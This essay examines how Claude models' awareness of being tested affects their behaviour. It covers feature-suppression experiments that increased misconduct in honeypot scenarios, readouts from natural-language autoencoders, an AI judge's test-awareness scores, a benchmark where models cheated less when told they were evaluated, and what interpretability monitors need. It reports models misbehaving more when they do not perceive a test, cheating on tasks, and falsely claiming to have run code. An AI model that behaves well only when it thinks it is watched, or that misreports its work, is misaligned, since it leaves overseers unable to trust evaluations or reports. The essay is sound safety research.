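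The ranking is weak evidence by itself. The top ten for the honeypots also included features for word fragments and for the ends of polite requests, and the researchers chose the features whose labels suggested test-awareness. But on the honeypots, they measured the features only while the model read the scenario, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the activations.

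### Suppressing 14 patterns

The researchers added six more features and four directions taken from pairs of short prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The difference between the model's activations on the two prompts gives a direction for fictional situations. They then steered the model away from each of the 14 directions at every token. They chose the steering strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that did not garble the replies, and excluded any replies that were still garbled.

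| Model and change | Replies that mention a test | Misconduct in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, unchanged | Over 80% | 0% |
| One of 14 test-related directions suppressed | Fewer in every case | Between 0% and 8–9% |
| One of ten random features suppressed | Fewer, but by a smaller amount | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unchanged | Not compared here | About 11% |

The random features are a necessary control because disturbing a model in any direction may change its behaviour. Similarly, a driver who brakes when a passenger shouts "red light" may be reacting to the words or just to the shout, and shouting an unrelated word another time would help to tell which. Suppressing random features also made the model mention tests less often, so part of the drop for the test-related directions may be unrelated to what they represent. But only suppression of the test-related directions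 led to misconduct.

That is unlikely to be luck. Suppose that seven (an invented figure) of the 24 directions led to some misconduct. If what a direction represented made no difference, the chance that all seven would be among the 14 test-related ones would be about 1%.

The control is incomplete, though, because the researchers matched the random features to the strength of the ten test-related features but not to the strengths of the four directions taken from prompts. A large effect from one of these four could partly reflect a stronger intervention. The researchers were suppressing one of them when the model deleted the incriminating files in the leaking scenario.

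A random feature may also have little to do with the scenario. "Fake or suspicious content" makes words such as "fraud" more likely, so suppressing it might make the model less alert to wrongdoing rather than less aware of a test. In one example from a separate set of audits, though, the model used data marked "do not use" with that feature suppressed but acknowledged that it was breaking the rules, which counts against this explanation. A closer control would suppress features that are just as active on the honeypots but concern something else, such as the layout of business documents.

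### How much of the good behaviour depended on it

Anthropic concluded that the model's avoidance of misconduct is "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness". The effect varied from test to test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested raised misconduct from zero to a few percent, or one or a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, misconduct stayed at zero. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, had misbehaved in over 40% of the sabotage scenarios, so test-awareness probably does not account for most of the improvement there.

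The 8–9% figure is the highest from 14 attempts, at strengths the researchers had chosen to produce large effects, and steering can push activations beyond their normal range. It should not be taken as the model's true rate of misconduct. The experiment provides much better evidence that suppressing some of these directions can worsen the model's behavior than it does about how the model behaves when it takes a situation to be real.

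It is also unclear how the effect works. In the separate audits, the model generally behaved worse under settings where it mentioned tests less often. Anthropic suggests that an internal pattern might both lead the model to mention tests and restrain its misconduct, or that writing about tests might restrain it. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by stopping the model from writing about tests while leaving the internal pattern unchanged.

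Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators. It suspects that recognising a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more prominent. Even if this harmless explanation is right, evaluators would still underestimate the risk of misconduct with real users.

### Correlations in the same report

The researchers then tested whether the four features mattered without altering the model. They had the earlier snapshot reply to each honeypot ten times, because the final model mentioned tests too often for a useful comparison. The features were modestly better than chance at identifying replies that mentioned a test. Among replies that did not, they were slightly better than chance at separating good behaviour from bad.

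These readings covered the replies as well as the prompts, so the researchers warned that the features might only be responding to a remark about a test that the model had already written. Yet they took the link between the features and misconduct, which came from the same readings, to suggest that the features "play some role in inhibiting misaligned tendencies". The same objection applies to that link, since a written refusal could also activate the features.

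When the researchers repeated the analysis using only the prompts, both links were weaker but still present. This rules out the reply as the cause, and the researchers counted the link with remarks about tests as some evidence of a causal role. But a common cause is still possible. An implausible company name, for example, might activate a feature and separately lead the model to mention a test.

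So even specialists who had run a controlled intervention read some causation into correlations in the same report. Their reading was more reasonable than a newspaper reader's would be, because the suppression results had already made a causal role plausible and they stressed that the features explained only a small part of the variation. Psychotherapists hold a weaker version of lay people's belief that the brain affects the mind more than the reverse, and these evaluators may likewise be less prone than lay people to read correlations as causes, but not immune. But a few sentences in a technical report are poor evidence of how the evaluators think, and the habit may have nothing to do with brains.

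Press coverage preserved most of the distinction. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that suppressing the features had increased misconduct "in some cases". But before mentioning that experiment, it described how the features grew during training and concluded that the model "appeared to learn" to recognise when it was being set up and to avoid behaviour that safety researchers dislike. The claim about recognition fits the growth of the features fairly well, but the claim about avoidance needs evidence from the suppression experiment.

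### From suppression to written readouts

Anthropic has repeated the suppression experiment on later models. In his post *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that suppression led to "modest increases" in certain forms of misbehaviour by that model. He summarises it as "If the model thinks it is being evaluated, it engages in less misaligned behavior." This summary, though natural, turns a result about a few directions in the activations into a claim about what the model thinks. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that suppression increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

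In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use. It made a separate claim about behavior, writing that test-awareness had so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

More recently, the company's evaluators have used a tool that describes activations in words. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains how it works. One network turns an activation *a* into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone:

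a → description → â

Training rewards the two networks when the rebuilt activation â is close to the original. A description can therefore score well by capturing information in the activation, whether or not the model uses that information. In this respect, the tool is more like a probe than a steering experiment. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. That advice seems especially relevant here because a sentence such as "the model believes this is a test" already sounds like an explanation, while a probe gives a number that the reader has to interpret.

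Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, relies on these readouts. An AI investigator based on Claude examined transcripts that a monitoring system had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot of the model. In one published example, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. It declined to make major decisions for the user and kept suggesting that they turn to other people and a therapist. Nobody in the conversation had mentioned graders, but the readouts described the conversation as "a reward-model scoring example" and as being under evaluation.

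The readouts cannot show whether the model treated the user well because it represented the conversation as a test, and Anthropic reports no suppression experiment in this part of the card. A model trained to support vulnerable users might have given the same advice anyway. It would be more worrying if the good advice depended on the model expecting a grader. The evaluators concluded that the behaviours they had found were not signs of "significant misalignment concerns", partly because those behaviours resembled those of earlier models.

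For some verdicts, a readout may be enough. In another example, the model had no way to run code but told the user that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The readouts at those words included "never actually ran it in the session". The transcript already shows that the claim was false, but the readouts add evidence that the model had this information when it made the claim, which helps in judging whether it was lying or confused. An evaluator can conclude that the model had the information without showing that the information caused the false claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 contains a similar judgement, that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware when its actions are transgressive. Readouts are suitable evidence for this if "aware" means only that the information is present, but they are not sufficient if it means that the model takes the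 information into account and acts regardless.

### A causal score without an experiment

The clearest case of a causal claim based on readouts concerns Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. An AI investigator reviewed each audit transcript with interpretability tools, and an AI judge scored it from 1 to 10 for test-awareness. According to an essay on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

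A score of 6 or higher means that the readouts connect the state to "a concrete choice or action the model takes". On this scale, the definition of test-awareness includes letting it "shape a substantive choice". So the judge has to read about an internal pattern and a decision, and decide whether one influenced the other. A judge who sees a readout about a test next to a cautious reply could easily connect them, though the model might have been just as cautious without the pattern. The essay's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of test-awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

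An outside test suggests why it matters whether a model knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 a task on which they tend to cheat, and added a sentence at the start of some runs saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, which is built on the same model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it.

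The sentence therefore lowered cheating by 27 percentage points in the newer model and by only 4 in the older one. The judge's scores for the two generations differ much less, at 43% and 35%. The tests used different tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that counting the transcripts in which awareness seems to matter is a poor way to measure how much it matters. The author calls the results tentative and chose the most telling of several possible changes to the prompt. The sentence also changed the input, so the result doesn't identify which internal patterns were involved or show how the model behaves when it works out for itself that it is being tested.

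Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test-awareness may be more common than the company believes. This leaves open how much test-awareness affects behaviour, since it could be common and have little effect, or be rare and account for most of the good behaviour in the scenarios where it occurs.

An AI, rather than a person, gives the scores, which matters because carry-over is a hypothesis about people. A judge model that connects readouts to actions too readily may have learned this from human writing or may be following the scale. People still designed the scale and decided that reading could settle the question. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also notes that the AI evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they assess. If they agree, it may be because they share the same assumptions.

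### Do the tools help auditors?

Evaluators who overinterpret internal evidence might still reach the right answer more often with it than without it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that AI agents able to read written descriptions of activations did better than baselines on an auditing benchmark. The researchers also used these descriptions in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where independent methods supported the findings drawn from them.

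This is good evidence that the readouts contain useful clues. An auditor can reach the right answer from a clue that is a by-product rather than a cause, just as a detective can identify a burglar from a footprint that didn't cause the burglary. Success on a benchmark therefore doesn't show that auditors have identified causes.

A higher success rate also doesn't show how often the tool misleads people when there is nothing to find. To measure that, researchers could give human auditors a set of models, some with a planted flaw and some without. One group of auditors would get genuine readouts, another would get readouts from unrelated conversations, and a third would get none. If the second group wrongly judged more of the models without a planted flaw to be flawed than the third did, the auditors would be giving weight to internal evidence because of where it seemed to come from.

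### What a monitor needs

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team is moving away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and tools that do this already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

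Like a barometer that warns of a storm, such a monitor can be useful without measuring a cause. Misconduct only has to be more likely when the reading is high:

P(misconduct | high reading) > P(misconduct | low reading)

For a repair that works by lowering the reading, the intervention itself has to reduce misconduct:

P(misconduct | *do*(reading lowered)) < P(misconduct)

An internal pattern can predict misconduct without causing it. If the pattern were only a by-product and a developer trained the model to keep the reading low, the misconduct could continue without triggering the monitor. The developer would have lost a working monitor and gained nothing. A monitor also needs the correlation to hold in real use, where prompts differ from those in the tests. Knowing the cause helps to predict when the monitor will fail, so explanation still matters for monitoring.

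Correcting a test score for test-awareness goes beyond monitoring because it relies on a causal assumption. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 scenarios. In 40, the readouts indicate that the model took the scenario for a test, and it never misbehaves. In the other 60, it misbehaves three times. The overall rate is 3%, but an evaluator who discards the 40 as unreliable will report 5%. The higher figure is the better estimate if the model would have misbehaved at the same rate in those 40 had it not recognised the test. If those scenarios also gave the model little temptation to misbehave, 3% may be closer. The readouts alone don't show which estimate is better, because they don't show what the model would have done if it hadn't recognised the test.

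Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by using the readings to improve their tests. In the Sonnet 4.5 study, the emails in one blackmail scenario activated all four features linked to fake content and AI safety. An evaluator could rewrite the emails until the features were less active, then run the scenario again. Comparing the model's behavior with the old and new emails would test whether the rewriting made a difference, so the features would only have to reliably indicate which scenarios seem artificial.
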